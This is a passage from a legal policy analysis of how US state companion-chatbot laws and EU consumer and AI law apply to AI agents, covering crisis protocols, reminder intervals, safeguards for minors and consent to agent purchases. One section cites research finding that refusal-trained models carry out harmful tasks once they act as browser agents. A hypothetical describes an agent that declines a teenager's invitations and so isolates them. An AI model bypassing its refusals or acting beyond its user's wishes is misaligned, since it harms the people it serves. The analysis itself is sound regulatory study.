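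Oregon also requires escalation, guided by clinical practice. Hawaii, California and Colorado require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, and Connecticut requires them for detection. Tobey and colleagues call Hawaii's the only law besides Oregon's with even an indirect reference to clinical practice, but this overlooks the other three states.

If the law requires a company to have the protocol in order to offer the product, the company can break the law before any user is harmed. But a company whose protocol works only in the chat window could argue that it meets this requirement, even if the same product also handles mail and purchases. No court has ruled on that argument.

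MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a review by a company that tracks state legislation, lists the four states that extend the protocol to other dangers. Connecticut and Rhode Island cover violence towards others, and Georgia and Washington cover self-harm related to eating disorders. None of these extensions addresses where the software encounters the danger.

### The duty step by step when no one is reading the screen

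A protocol has up to five steps. The operator detects a sign of crisis, controls what the software produces in response, refers the user to help, escalates if the signs are severe or persistent, and reports to the state or the public.

Detection is technically the easiest step to extend to agents. An operator that checks chat messages for signs of crisis can run the same check on any text that reaches the model, including emails and web pages. Showing that the check works there is harder. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), still a draft in August, accept a method as evidence-based only if researchers have validated it and tested how reliably it separates people at risk from people who are not. The examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and one item of a common depression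 questionnaire. Clinicians use these tools by asking a person questions. A chatbot can ask its user a follow-up question, but an inbox manager sorting mail while its user is asleep cannot. A method that works on answers to direct questions may work badly on remarks in an email.

The rules on harmful content carry over better, and in some states they protect people other than the user. Connecticut requires measures against "any output that encourages" suicide, self-harm or violence, whoever receives it, and Georgia's wording is similarly open. A dangerous message from the companion app to its user's sister would be what these rules are meant to prevent. California's rule is narrower because it concerns content produced "to the user".

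However, these rules were written for text, and an agent also acts. It may complete a purchase without writing anything that encourages self-harm. Colorado's draft rules come closest to covering this. They describe protocols that stop a service from giving a response that "provides means or methods for" self-harm or otherwise facilitates it. A completed order could arguably do that, although the rule still refers to a "response to a user".

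Moving from chat to agents weakens the referral step most. In a chat, the user sees the hotline number because it appears in the reply they are waiting for, but an agent's user may have closed the app days ago. New York requires the notice upon detection, but none of the five laws in the table requires that the user see it. An operator might therefore comply by putting the notice in a task log that the user opens days later. A push notification or text message would be far better, and most agents already need such a channel to ask for approvals.

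None of the five laws explicitly requires the agent to stop what it is doing, either. When a chatbot replies with a hotline number, it changes the subject for that moment, but an agent could send the notice and carry on with the task that caused the concern.

Escalation depends on repeated or severe signs. Colorado's draft counts signs as repeated if they "recur throughout a user's interactions" with the service, and as severe if an evidence-based method shows a heightened risk. A user who gives an agent one instruction a month has few chances to show repeated signs. Neither Georgia's act nor the April wording of Colorado's defines what escalation involves. The Colorado draft suggests that operators describe when a human reviews a case and when, if ever, they contact emergency services, but it leaves those decisions to the operators.

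The reports that California will require from operators could make agents look safer than they are. From July 2027, operators must report how many referral notices they issued in the previous year. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have counted how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts. The enacted version does not count crises that an agent detects without sending a notice.

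Colorado's draft would close part of this gap. Operators would have to report what share of their referrals concerned real risk, and the draft suggests that they describe any circumstances in which they detect a risk without offering a crisis resource or involving a human. They would also have to report the total number of conversations, so the state can judge whether the number of referrals is high or low. The conversation count means little for an inbox manager, which may handle four thousand emails after a single conversation with its user. The wording may have changed since August, because the Colorado Attorney General planned to circulate a revised draft by 23 September.

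### A letter, an order and a stranger

Three cases show how much the wording of each law's trigger matters. The table shows only whether the trigger fits, not whether the law covers the agent at all.

| Case | New York | California | Connecticut | Colorado | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inbox manager finds a despairing letter from its user to a friend | No | Arguably | No | Probably not | Arguably |
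| The shopper receives an order that is worrying only in light of earlier messages | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| A third party shows distress to the correspondent | No | Probably not | No | Probably not | Arguably, for detection |

In the first case, the user writes to a friend and says plainly that they no longer want to live. The inbox manager reads the message the next time it goes through the mail. The New York and Connecticut protections don't apply because the user said this to the friend, not to the agent. In Colorado, an operator would argue that a message to somebody else is not a "user prompt". Engineers sometimes call everything that enters a model its prompt, which would include the message, but "user prompt" more naturally means something the user addressed to the software.

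California's trigger is met because the user has expressed suicidal thoughts, and Georgia's is met even more easily. But these statutes probably do not cover the inbox manager. They could matter in practice for a general assistant with access to its user's email. Such an assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot in California, and its operator would then have to take seriously the argument that the duty extends to the mailbox.

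The outcome changes if the user pastes the same letter into the agent and asks it to correct the spelling before sending it. Colorado's trigger then applies because the user has given the agent a prompt that concerns suicidal thoughts. New York's and Connecticut's triggers probably apply too, although an operator could argue that the user was still speaking to the friend. In both versions, the agent has read the same letter and the user is in the same danger.

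In the second case, the user asks the shopper for an ordinary household product, and the order is worrying only because of what this user told the same assistant two weeks earlier. Here the speaker and the addressee both fit, but it is unclear whether an order "expresses" anything. Connecticut's word "clearly" probably excludes the order. New York's "reasonable efforts" might include remembering what the user said before, particularly as a product must retain information about its user to count as an AI companion there.

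The earlier messages should already have triggered a referral, so the question in this case is whether the operator must connect the two events. Colorado's draft is the most helpful here, as it suggests that operators explain how they treat implicit signs and how they respond to risk that builds up over repeated interactions. But these are suggestions for what to include in a report, and an operator could truthfully answer that its shopping tool ignores earlier chats.

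That answer is probably true because of how companies build agents. An assistant may hand a purchase to a separate process that receives only the product, the budget and the deadline. This is cheaper and protects privacy, since a shop's website can't extract personal details from a process that never had them. But it also removes the only information that made the order worrying. An operator could solve this by having the main assistant, which has the history, check the order before passing it on. If the check raises a concern, the assistant can hold the order and write to the user, which returns them to a conversation where the rest of the protocol works. Some of these messages will reach people who only wanted the product, but a delayed parcel and a kindly worded question do little harm.

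In the third case, the correspondent phones a garage about a refund, and the man who answers says that the business has failed and he can't go on. He is speaking directly to the agent but is not its user, so New York's and Connecticut's protocols do not protect him. On a literal reading, Georgia requires operators to identify expressions of severe harm from anyone, but the protocol refers only "users" to help. Georgia defines a user as a person who "interacts with an AI companion chatbot for personal use", which does not seem to describe a man answering a business phone.

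That definition could matter to the sister of the companion app's user. She interacts with the app whenever she answers one of its messages, and she does so for personal reasons. If she wrote back that she was thinking of harming herself, she could fairly claim to be a user under Georgia's law, and the operator would have to refer her to help. Her argument would be weaker in the other states in the table.

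In most states, a friend's letter about a bad month, received in an inbox that an agent manages, meets neither condition, because the friend is not the user and the letter is not addressed to the agent.

In all three cases the law sets only a minimum. A language model trained by its developer to respond to distress may offer the man at the garage a hotline number even if no law requires it. Whether it would do so reliably in the middle of a task is an empirical question.

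### How well models respond

The best-known figures on users in crisis come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or more than a million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of all messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, and warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. These estimates cover only what people typed to ChatGPT, so they do not measure how often an agent would come across similar words in someone's mail.

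OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader judged that 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's answers met the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another on whether an answer was good only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and that ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first but give an unsafe answer many messages later. By October, it reported more than 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. Even if that figure holds in ordinary use, it may not carry over to agents, whose task records can be just as long but consist mostly of web pages, error messages and tool results.

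Ambiguous cases are a separate weakness. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Services*, put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each, and compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. ChatGPT and Claude matched the clinicians fairly well on questions of very low and very high risk but were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The shopper's order falls in that middle range and gives the model less information than a question would.

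Healthier Colorado (2026), a campaign group that supported the state's bill, cites a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open* of young Americans who had turned to AI for mental health advice. More than 40% said they were never referred to professional help or crisis resources. Many people who ask for advice about stress do not need a hotline, so this figure is not a failure rate. It does suggest that referrals were far from automatic even in ordinary chats, the setting the protocols were designed for.

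Research comparing the same model in chat and with tools has mostly concerned harmful requests. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) built a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser, and found that models which refused such requests as chatbots often went ahead with them as agents. The models are two years old, and newer ones may behave more consistently.

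Refusing a harmful request is also different from noticing that someone is in distress, so the study does not show that an agent would overlook a despairing letter. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model that passed a test in the chat window would still pass once it has a browser and a payment card. Colorado's draft would require operators to describe whether their protocols "continue to perform reliably" after changes to the service. Adding tools is plainly such a change, so an operator that turns its chatbot into an agent would have to explain how it retested the protocol.

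### Whether looking for signs of crisis is surveillance

Extending the duty to everything an agent reads is the obvious remedy for the letter to the friend, but privacy advocates have a serious objection, which applies to some extent even to chatbots. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor and analyse conversations to find suicidal users, and may end up keeping sensitive mental health information. This could conflict with their duties under privacy law.

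The objection is much stronger for an inbox. Someone who emails a friend about their despair, unlike someone who tells a chatbot, has not chosen to share it with the software and may have avoided doing so on purpose. If people learn that software checks their emails for signs of illness, some will write less openly to those best placed to help them. Scanning also affects everyone who writes to the user, none of whom agreed to it.

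An agent that already reads a user's mail with permission needs no new access to check it for signs of crisis. But the user gave permission only for sorting and answering mail. A flag that marks someone as possibly suicidal is new information about their health, which the operator, a hacker or a court could later use.

A better reply is that an operator can check for signs of crisis without keeping the result. The agent could show its user a notice, add one to an anonymous count and delete the result. State reporting requirements would not prevent this, because California bars identifiers and personal information from the reports and Colorado's draft does the same. Colorado's April wording also excludes police from the services to which an operator may refer a user, so a referral would not have to lead to a police visit. However, Colorado's escalation rules depend on noticing recurring signs,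 which an operator can't do if it deletes every result.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If 0.05% of messages contain real signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates, there would be 500 such messages in a million. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 450 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so roughly 22 of every 23 alarms would be false. The detector's error rates are invented for the example, and the proportion of worrying messages in an inbox full of receipts and newsletters is probably even lower.

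How much false alarms matter depends on what follows each alarm. A discreet notice with a hotline number takes a few seconds to read, and 22 unnecessary notices may be acceptable for one that reaches someone in danger. The same number of false alarms would be far too many if each one led an employee to read the user's mail or call the user's family.

These considerations favour different rules for different parts of an agent's work. Whatever the user says to the agent, or gives it to edit or send, should trigger the full protocol, because the user has chosen to share it with the agent. For the rest of the mailbox, the user could decide in advance whether to turn on checks, which would only ever result in a notice to the user. The drawback is that some people who most need help will leave the checks off. On this view, New York's phrase "to the AI companion" is a reasonable privacy boundary,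 even if its drafters were probably only describing a chat. However, the phrase leaves unclear whether the protocol covers a letter that the user asks the agent to correct.

### No crisis duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of California's crisis protocol requirement. Its ban on exploiting vulnerable people could apply to a company that made a suicidal user's condition worse, but it does not oblige anyone to offer help. Many companies will run the same protocol in Europe as in the United States because that is simpler than removing it, so European users will benefit from the California requirement.

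The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also makes it harder to scan an inbox. It gives special protection to health information, which would almost certainly include a flag for suicidal risk. A provider would usually need explicit consent to create such a flag, and the user could consent for their own letters but not for the friend's. The regulation's exception for protecting someone's life covers health data only where the person is physically or legally unable to consent.

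The AI Act may discourage providers from detecting a crisis during phone calls. It treats inferring emotions from a voice as a high-risk use, so a provider that trained its agent to recognise despair in a caller's tone would have to meet all the high-risk duties from December 2027. The provider could avoid those duties by having the agent respond only to the caller's words. The agent might then give a hotline number to a man who says he can't go on, but not to one whose despair shows only in his voice.

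## Protections that depend on time, age and attachment

A crisis protocol responds to something the user expresses. Other protections in the same laws depend on how long people have been using a chatbot, how old they are, or how attached to it they may become. An operator can get some evidence about all three from a chat window, but much less from an agent that works alone all day and sends its user an occasional message.

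### Reminders at fixed intervals

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the beginning of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions".

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores argues that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway. He thinks an interruption can stop some of them from growing attached.

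Other states differ on who gets the reminder and how often. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, California's SB 243 requires the reminder only for users the operator knows are minors, and it must also tell them to take a break. Connecticut shortens the interval to an hour, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026), which described the bill shortly before the governor signed it. The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026 would let operators replace the three-hour notice to adults with a label that stays visible throughout the conversation.

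| Rule | Who gets repeated notices | How often |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user | Every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| Connecticut, from January 2027 | Every user | Every hour |
| Colorado, draft rules for adults | Every adult user | Every three hours, or a permanent label |
| EU, Article 50 guidelines | People in riskier situations | Periodically, with no fixed interval |

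The fixed intervals work best against a single very long conversation. Someone who talks to the companion app for fifty minutes every evening gets only one notice a day, because they never reach even Connecticut's hourly mark. Yet a year of such evenings may create a stronger attachment than one very long conversation.

### Nine hours, two messages and one reply

Suppose the inbox manager works from 8:00 to 17:00. At 10:00 it asks to move a dentist's appointment, and the user answers "yes" at 10:05. At 16:30 it sends a summary of the day, which the user reads but does not answer. New York's exclusion for efficiency tools would normally exempt this agent, so suppose also that its operator markets it as a companion.

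New York's notice rule does not define when an interaction begins or ends, which determines how many reminders the operator owes. Software companies often count sessions, meaning the time between opening an app and leaving it, but the rule refers to interactions, a term that can be read in at least three ways.

| What counts as the interaction | Length | Repeated notices in New York | Repeated notices in Connecticut |
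|---|---|---|---|
| All the time the agent is working | 9 hours | 3 | 9 |
| The time from its first message to its last | 6½ hours | 2 | 6 |
| The time when user and agent are exchanging messages | 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |

If the agent's working time counts, the operator in New York would send three reminders on a day when the agent had only two things to tell the user. Each reminder would say that the user is not communicating with a human, even though the user would not be communicating with anyone at the time.

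Counting only the live exchange fits the purpose of the reminders better. The governor's announcement, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, says they are meant to "interrupt extended use", and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* refers to "extended sessions". Five minutes of messages is not extended use. On this reading, the operator owes one notice, at 10:00, and could provide it with a clear line in the message about the dentist. No court has settled this question, and with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, a cautious operator might send the extra reminders anyway.

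The live-exchange reading needs to allow for pauses, or a teenager who chats for two hours, eats dinner and chats for two more would never get a reminder. The Colorado Department of Law tries to allow for them by defining a continuous interaction as a sequence of exchanges that "regularly persists regardless of temporary pauses in activity". Such an interaction can span several conversation threads and even several chatbot characters.

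This definition works well for the teenager but less well for the inbox manager. One question and one answer are hardly a sequence. But if the user and the agent trade a few messages every day for weeks, their contact arguably persists regularly, and the whole period could become one continuous interaction. A notice every three hours would then mean eight a day, some in the middle of the night. An operator could avoid this by using the permanent label, but only if the user sees the agent's messages inside an app, because a label cannot stay on screen when the agent sends text messages.

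California's SB 243 requires no repeated reminder for a forty-year-old user of the inbox manager, however long the agent works. If the user is sixteen and the operator knows it, the same three readings apply, but the live-exchange reading is even more persuasive. The notice tells the user to take a break, and a person can take a break only from something they are doing. A pupil sitting in class while the agent sorts mail would have to pick up the phone to read the notice.

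### California's new limits for children

The same measurement problem will soon matter more in California. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which sets time limits for minors' use of chatbots, on 10 September 2026, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. According to the enacted heading in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the law adds a chapter to the state's code and amends section 22602, part of SB 243, so operators will have to read the two laws together.

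A press release from the California State Senate lists default settings that only a parent can change, including time limits, no notifications and limits on what the chatbot remembers between conversations. These are sensible settings for a companion character that messages a lonely child at midnight. For an agent, each needs interpretation:

- A time limit could count the child's minutes on screen or the agent's hours of work. Nine hours of sorting mail would use up almost any daily limit if the agent's own work counted.
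- With notifications off, the inbox manager could not ask about the dentist unless the child happened to open the app. It would have to wait, or decide alone.
- Limits on memory could make the agent forget its instructions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the July 2026 version defines an "ephemeral mode" that deletes anything personal the user has entered within 48 hours after the interaction. If that includes a standing instruction, the agent would lose it two days later.

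The second is the most worrying because a rule meant to leave children alone could lead an agent to act without asking them. An operator could avoid this by having the agent stop whenever it needs approval, but the listed defaults do not include this.

### Reminders tied to events

The European Commission's guidelines set no interval for reminders. In paragraph 40, the Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including conversations with children or elderly people, situations where users may be in distress or at risk of "addiction-like behaviours", AI companions, and cases where people need "awareness and control over the actions of AI agents". The Commission also warns against too many reminders, because people stop noticing banners they see all the time.

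For agents, the guidelines tie disclosure to events such as authorisation and reporting. On its nine-hour day, the inbox manager would give one notice with its 10:00 question and another with its 16:30 summary. In long phone calls, the Commission suggests reminders after an interruption or when the AI changes its role. Tying notices to events suits agents better than counting hours, because the number of notices then depends on how often the user is there to read one.

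These notices still add little for someone who has used the inbox manager for weeks and knows that it is an AI. That person needs to know that it moved an appointment and answered fourteen letters in their name to keep the control that paragraph 40 mentions. The guidelines do not clearly require an agent to report either action.

### Finding out who is a minor

The safeguards for minors protect users and account holders, so the operator has to know how old those people are. Outside Colorado and Georgia, most operators can wait for signs that a user is under 18. According to Tobey and colleagues, Georgia requires operators to estimate age only where an estimate is proportionate to the risk that the user can reach features capable of producing sexually explicit content. A Georgia operator whose shopping agent cannot produce such content might therefore not have to estimate age.

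Colorado's draft is more demanding. An operator could not rely only on users' claims about their age, or make an official identity document the only way to prove it. It could not treat a user as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive age estimate. It would also have to reassess ages as new evidence appears, including payment methods, earlier interactions and remarks in conversation. The draft's examples of such remarks include repeated talk about high school and conversations about parents in which the user is consistently the child.

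An agent has access to far more evidence of a user's age than a chatbot does, and much of it is misleading. If a mother's inbox is full of letters from her son's school, software that looks for school topics could easily classify her as fifteen and switch off features she pays for. A teenager who uses a parent's card and asks only for headphones would look like an adult. The draft refers to signals from a user's "behavior and inputs", which suggests what the user tells the agent rather than everything in the mailbox. What the user tells the agent is probably also more accurate evidence. The draft also lets operators collect only the data they need to estimate age, which is another reason not to search the mail.

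The operator has no duty to estimate the age of a child who is not the user, such as the user's fourteen-year-old sister if the companion app messages her.

### What the safeguards block

The safeguards concern sexual content, rewards, emotional manipulation and privacy settings. The rules on sexual content are the easiest to extend to agents, because an operator can filter an image or message the same way wherever the software produces it.

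Colorado's act bars operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. People tend to keep checking when they cannot tell which visit will bring a reward. The draft rules count badges, login streaks, prize wheels and extra features for frequent users as rewards, so the companion app could not unlock its gift-buying tool after thirty evenings in a row. Sending a teenager news of a bargain at random times of day may have a similar effect, but the rules probably would not stop the shopper from doing it, because the bargain comes from a shop and the operator could say the shopper was only doing its job.

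The draft's limits on memory would change agents most. A minor's account would start with its most protective settings, so the service could not keep information from earlier interactions unless someone changed those settings. A chatbot can work without that information, but an agent managing an inbox needs it to keep track of which of the user's friends it has already answered. Operators may argue that a month of work is one long interaction, so there are no earlier interactions to forget. They would then be relying on a broad idea of continuous interaction that they would rather avoid when counting reminders.

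Colorado's draft would also give parents tools to manage a child's privacy and account settings. It names two controls, one over memory and one over the use of the child's data for training. For an agent, a parent would probably care more about a spending limit and a list of people the agent may contact. "Account settings" is broad enough to include both, but the draft does not mention them.

### Colorado's proposed factors

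Colorado's act requires operators to take "technically feasible measures" against sexual content in chatbot conversations with minors, and "reasonable measures" against emotional dependence. An earlier summary by the Colorado General Assembly described the second duty as preventing "statements that simulate emotional dependence", and The Colorado Sun gave romantic role-playing as an example. The enacted wording is wider and covers any response that simulates "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports".

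Under section 11.3 of the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law would judge technical feasibility by considering whether other companies already use comparable safeguards, whether products on the market could reduce the risk, and whether the operator tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios with minors. If no good safeguard exists, the operator may have to alter the service substantially or not offer it. An operator that claims a measure was not feasible would benefit from records showing that it tried the measure and considered alternatives.

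Section 11.4, on emotional dependence, lists chatbot behaviour that operators should test for, such as claiming to be human, asking a child to keep conversations secret, presenting itself as the child's most important relationship, or expressing loneliness or guilt to keep the child talking. The department would also look at monitoring and how promptly the operator fixed weaknesses.

One factor in both sections is whether safeguards still work after model updates or new product features. That factor fits agents well. For example, the companion app's operator could not rely on tests done before it added the messaging and gift tools.

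The list of behaviour fits them less well because it covers only what software expresses. The companion app, asked to "deal with" a sixteen-year-old's messages, might politely decline three invitations from friends, leaving the teenager alone for the weekend. It would not have asked for secrecy or claimed to be lonely, and its conversation with the user would pass every test in section 11.4. A regulator could argue that the app's replies to the friends were responses that isolate the user from real-world supports, but the act refers to a response that "simulates" isolation, and the teenager was actually isolated.

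The versions of the rules discussed here are not final. The department issued a revised interim draft on 6 October, and its numbering may differ from the August version's. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the 26 October public hearing asked the Attorney General to revisit the rules and complained about the tight schedule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined two consumer organisations in asking for stronger rules.

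In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the October draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027. The department promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

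Some parents think the act is too weak. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they object to words like "reasonable" and "technically feasible" and want legislators to strengthen the law next year. The draft factors partly address this complaint, because they let the state check an operator's claims against its test records and what competitors do. But because these are only factors that a regulator "will consider", there is still room for argument in every case.

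### Reasonable measures or a test of capability

According to Tobey and colleagues, Connecticut's act forbids companies to offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, so it does not rely mainly on reasonable measures. Its list of harmful interactions is longer than in other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions.

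Under Colorado's approach, an operator whose companion told a child to keep secrets could defend itself by showing that it had tested for this behaviour, monitored the service and fixed the fault quickly. Under Connecticut's, good testing might even count against the operator, since a test that uncovers the behaviour also makes it foreseeable.

There is a reasonable case for applying Connecticut's test to agents. An agent gains abilities each time its operator connects a new tool, often without any change to the underlying model, and a company can easily keep relying on safeguards designed for an earlier version. A capability test requires the company to reassess what the product can do. It also takes effect before any harm occurs, which matters more for agents because an operator can delete a bad message from a chat but can't recall one that an agent has sent to a child's classmates.

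The objection to the capability test is that almost any general assistant is capable of almost any kind of conversation. There may be no company willing to offer a general assistant to a sixteen-year-old in Connecticut who wants help buying a laptop, because the same product could be drawn into something resembling therapy. An operator can't truthfully answer that its safeguards make the listed harms impossible, because no filter for a language model is that reliable. The test comes close to a ban if "capable" covers rare failures despite good safeguards, but it is not so far from a reasonable-measures requirement if "capable" means likely in ordinary use.

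In 2025 the California Legislature passed AB 1064, which used a similar test of foreseeable capability, but the governor vetoed it. SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, followed a year later. It instead makes operators liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output, and requires them to document a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot.

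That requirement gets much of the benefit of Connecticut's approach with less burden. Adding a payment tool to a companion app would seem to be a substantial modification, so the operator would have to consider the new risks in advance but would not have to prove that nothing can go wrong. The requirement's effect will depend on how seriously operators and regulators take the word "substantially", because companies add tools in small steps that can each look minor.

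The capability test would still make sense for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as spending a child's savings or contacting adults the child doesn't know. An operator can completely remove those abilities from a minor's account, but it cannot completely remove the ability to discuss feelings. Connecticut applies the test to harmful interactions with the chatbot, where it is hardest to satisfy.

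### Whether relying on an agent is dependence

These laws address emotional dependence. A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 describes a seventeen-year-old boy in Texas who became isolated after forming a strong attachment to a chatbot. An analysis of SB 1119 describes companion chatbots as products marketed for emotional support and simulated friendship. The criteria in Colorado's draft include whether a service increases emotional intensity from one session to the next or encourages people to return for reassurance.

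Someone whose inbox agent has run their affairs for a year depends on it in practical ways, even if they feel no attachment to it. They may not know which bills are due, what they promised to whom, or how the agent has been describing them to other people.

One view is that dependence on an agent poses the same problem as emotional dependence on a companion. On this view, emotional dependence is dangerous partly because a company controls something a person cannot easily give up. An operator that holds a year of someone's correspondence can raise its price or steer their purchases, much as the operator of a companion can exploit loneliness. The agent may also isolate its user. If it answers every friend's letter competently, the friendships appear to continue while the user takes no part in them. The European Commission gives this view some support, since it names avoiding overreliance as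 one purpose of Article 50(1) and does not require the reliance to be emotional.

Others would call this reliance ordinary convenience. People rely on accountants, on a spouse who handles the bills, and on phones to remember numbers, and few would call this a harm that needs regulation. Delegating is often a sensible use of limited time. For someone with a disability that makes paperwork exhausting, an agent may reduce dependence on other people. The remedies in chatbot laws also make little sense here. Someone who rarely speaks to the agent managing their inbox would gain nothing from a notice that it is not human or advice to take a break from it.

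The convenience view is a much stronger reading of the existing laws. Colorado's act refers to emotional dependence, New York's definition of a companion requires a simulated relationship, and the cases that prompted legislators to act involved children attached to characters. Those cases don't show whether people who delegate their mail are harmed by that kind of reliance. A court that read "dependence" broadly enough to include reliance on an efficient assistant would have to explain why reliance on a calendar was different.

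Some uses fall between the two. An anxious user might ask the inbox manager whether each message sounds rude before sending it, then ask again to be sure, and after some months be unable to write to a colleague without checking. Every request concerns a task, but the user returns for reassurance, which is the pattern Colorado's draft describes. If the developer had tuned the agent to be more comforting at such moments because comforted users stay longer, treating it like a companion would be fair.

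Practical dependence needs other protections, mostly ones that make it easy to stop using the agent. Users could have a right to a plain summary of every commitment the agent has made, a copy of its notes that another service can read, and warning before the operator changes the price or closes the service. Reminders could be useful here too if they reported what the agent had done since the user last looked. The inbox manager's 16:30 summary already does this, though it helps only if someone reads it.

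## Consent when an agent makes the purchase

People who rely on an agent for months will eventually let it spend money, and the chatbot laws contain almost nothing about that. SB 243 and New York's companion law regulate what a chatbot says and the notices its operator gives, but not what it buys. California's 2019 bot law covers sales only when someone uses a hidden bot to deceive the other party. The April version of Colorado's bill mentions shopping and payments only to exclude software that helps with them. Washington's limits on manipulative engagement might stop a companion app from pleading with a child for gifts, but they apply less clearly if the app orders a gift itself with a saved card.

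Protection for purchases therefore comes from general consumer, contract and payment law. Legislators wrote much of that law for a person who reads a page, sees a price and presses a button. When an agent places the order, no person does any of this.

### The order button and the right to withdraw

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 governs most online purchases from businesses. Article 6 requires the trader to give the consumer information including the product's main characteristics, the total price and the trader's identity before the contract becomes binding. Article 8(2) requires the trader to show the main characteristics and total price again, clearly and prominently, just before the consumer places an order that costs money. For a subscription, the trader must also show its duration at that point.

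The consumer must then explicitly acknowledge that the order creates an obligation to pay. If the site uses a button, its label must read "order with obligation to pay" or something equally unambiguous, such as "buy now". If the trader gets the acknowledgement or the label wrong, the contract does not bind the consumer. In a 2022 case about a hotel room booked through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, even if the rest of the page makes clear that the consumer will have to pay.

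After delivery, the consumer has 14 days to withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. The trader must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The consumer usually pays to send the goods back, and pays for any loss of value caused by using them more than necessary to test them. If the trader never explained the right of withdrawal, the period lasts up to a year longer. Since June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have also had to offer a withdrawal function there, which an agent could presumably operate.

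The right of withdrawal is the most useful protection for the shopper's user because it doesn't depend on how the purchase came about. But it does not cover hotel rooms or event tickets for a particular date, or goods made to order, so an agent that books the wrong weekend leaves its user with only the hotel's cancellation terms. The right also gives weaker protection when the inbox manager renews a subscription. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a consumer whose free trial turns into a paid subscription normally has only one right of withdrawal, as long as the trader clearly stated the later price at the start. An agent that lets a subscription run on may therefore spend its user's money without the user getting a new chance to withdraw.

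Separate rules prohibit traders from manipulating buyers. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans practices that mislead or pressure consumers, and the Digital Services Act bans deptive design on online platforms. Both protect the decisions of consumers, whom they define as human beings.

### Whether software can acknowledge an obligation to pay

In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, the law professor Busch (2026) argues that EU consumer law rests on an unstated assumption that a human makes the purchasing decision. Legislators designed the disclosure rules around the limits of human attention, which agents do not share. For example, people need the price in large type next to the purchase button because they will not read forty pages of terms. An agent can read all the terms, so large type does not help it.

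Busch considers consent the harder problem because nobody has settled whether an agent can make the Article 8(2) acknowledgement for its user. The two plausible answers have very different consequences.

On one reading of Article 8(2), the agent's click counts as the user's. National contract law offers some support for this. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case about an airline's automated booking system, that a declaration comes from the person who uses the computer system and not from the system itself. The purpose of Article 8(2) also supports this reading. Legislators wanted to protect people from subscription traps, where they sign up for something without noticing that it costs money, whereas someone who tells an agent to buy a laptop knows that it costs money.

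On the second reading, only a human can acknowledge the obligation to pay, because the directive requires the trader to ensure that "the consumer" does so and to show that consumer the total price directly beforehand. Someone using a shopping agent knows that they will pay something but has not seen how much. The Court of Justice has been strict about button labels, which suggests that it might not accept this general awareness as a substitute. Any customer could then argue later that the contract had never bound them, so shops would sell to agents at their own risk.

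A court seems more likely to accept the first answer where the agent uses an ordinary checkout page. The shop has displayed everything the directive requires and labelled its button correctly, and it may be unable to tell that software pressed the button. A court would be reluctant to penalise a trader for something that happened on the customer's side.

Many agents will buy through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send structured requests to another without a page or button. Busch concludes that as agents move to APIs, complying with rules that assume a human at a screen becomes "structurally impossible".

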